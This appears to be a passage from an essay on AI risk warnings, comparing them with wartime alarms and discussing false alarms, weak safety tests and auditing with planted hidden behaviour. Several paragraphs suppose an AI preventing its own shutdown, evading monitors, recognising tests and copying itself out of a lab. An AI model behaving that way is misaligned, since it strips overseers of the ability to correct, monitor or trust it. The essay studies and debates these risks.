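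Critch and Krueger warned in 2020 that methods suited to weaker systems could create a false sense of security. They gave the example of turning off a malfunctioning system. This works for a simple machine, but politicians might refuse to shut down a system that distributed a country's food, and a sufficiently capable system might prevent its own shutdown.

False alarms can strengthen all of these assumptions. Each time a company worries about a model, releases it and sees no disaster, its tests and safeguards appear to have worked. But if none of those models could have caused a disaster, the company still doesn't know whether its tests would catch one that could.

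### Seeing a threat in every anomaly

The opposite assumption is that every odd result reveals a hidden threat. Someone who believes this can treat a model's bad behaviour as proof of danger and its good behaviour as proof that it is hiding something. The KGB made a similar mistake when it decided that NATO could use its defensive procedures to launch an attack.

Good behaviour in a test should not normally increase suspicion of a model, though some suspicion is reasonable because models can sometimes recognize tests. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has dangerous aims, and that a dangerous model would pass a test 95 per cent of the time and a harmless one 99 per cent of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only from 10 to 9.6 per cent. A pass therefore provides very little information, and the tester should look for a better test.

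In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) answer the charge that their work in AI will destroy the world. They complain that their critics have no standard argument or single text to reply to. That makes the debate frustrating, but a claim can be testable even if its supporters defend it in different ways.

People who suspect hidden threats should also state what would change their minds. A critic who objects to every model whatever the evidence is no more useful than a devil's advocate who objects to every assessment. Researchers could, for example, plant secret harmful behaviour in some models and ask auditors to find it without telling them which models were altered. If the auditors found nearly all the planted behaviour over several generations of models, and nothing similar in the unaltered ones, critics should become less suspicious of ordinary models.

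### Where the comparison with war fails

Borland's leaders can decide to attack, notice Arland's reserves and change their minds, but an accident with an AI system may involve no enemy to deter or provoke. Critch and Krueger imagine one group's system acquiring a crucial ability from an algorithm that another group published openly. The combination becomes dangerous although neither group planned it, so spies would have no hostile intention to discover.

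Other AI dangers are more like war, because people or AI models can react to precautions. Criminals who misuse a model can wait or change their methods, and a model with harmful aims might learn to avoid its monitors. If one company pauses, its rivals may speed up. Analysts therefore need to say which danger they mean before they apply lessons about deterrence or provocation.

There may be no attack date either, or even agreement that an attack has happened. Mengesha notes that AI harms lack the clear categories of nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks. For instance, if a model copied itself out of a laboratory but then failed to make itself more capable, some people would call it a near miss and others proof that the fears were exaggerated.

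It is also hard to tell when an AI alarm has proved false. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) expects that if humanity survives, alarmists who warned of a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade will declare that they were 90 per cent right. He contrasts them with the political scientist Hans Morgenthau, who wrote in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war and lost credibility as the years passed.

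Mueller is right that survival would barely test the forecast. It would multiply the odds in favour of a sceptic who gave a 1 per cent chance by only 1.1. But his list of failed prophecies is weaker evidence than it looks, because any society that can look back on predictions of its own extinction will find that they all failed. He agrees with a newspaper editorial that people can restrain a dangerous innovation once they decide to. If fear of nuclear war encouraged such restraint, some of the warnings he mocks may have helped to prevent it.

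If there is never a point when everyone agrees that an alarm was false, people have less reason to feel deceived, which could weaken the cry-wolf effect. But they may stop noticing a warning that never ends, as American police chiefs did with the yellow terrorism alert. People who give warnings could reduce this risk by making smaller predictions with dates. Yudkowsky asked sceptics what AI would be unable to do within two years. Someone could also ask Hubinger what he expects to see within two years if he is right, and what result would lower his estimate.
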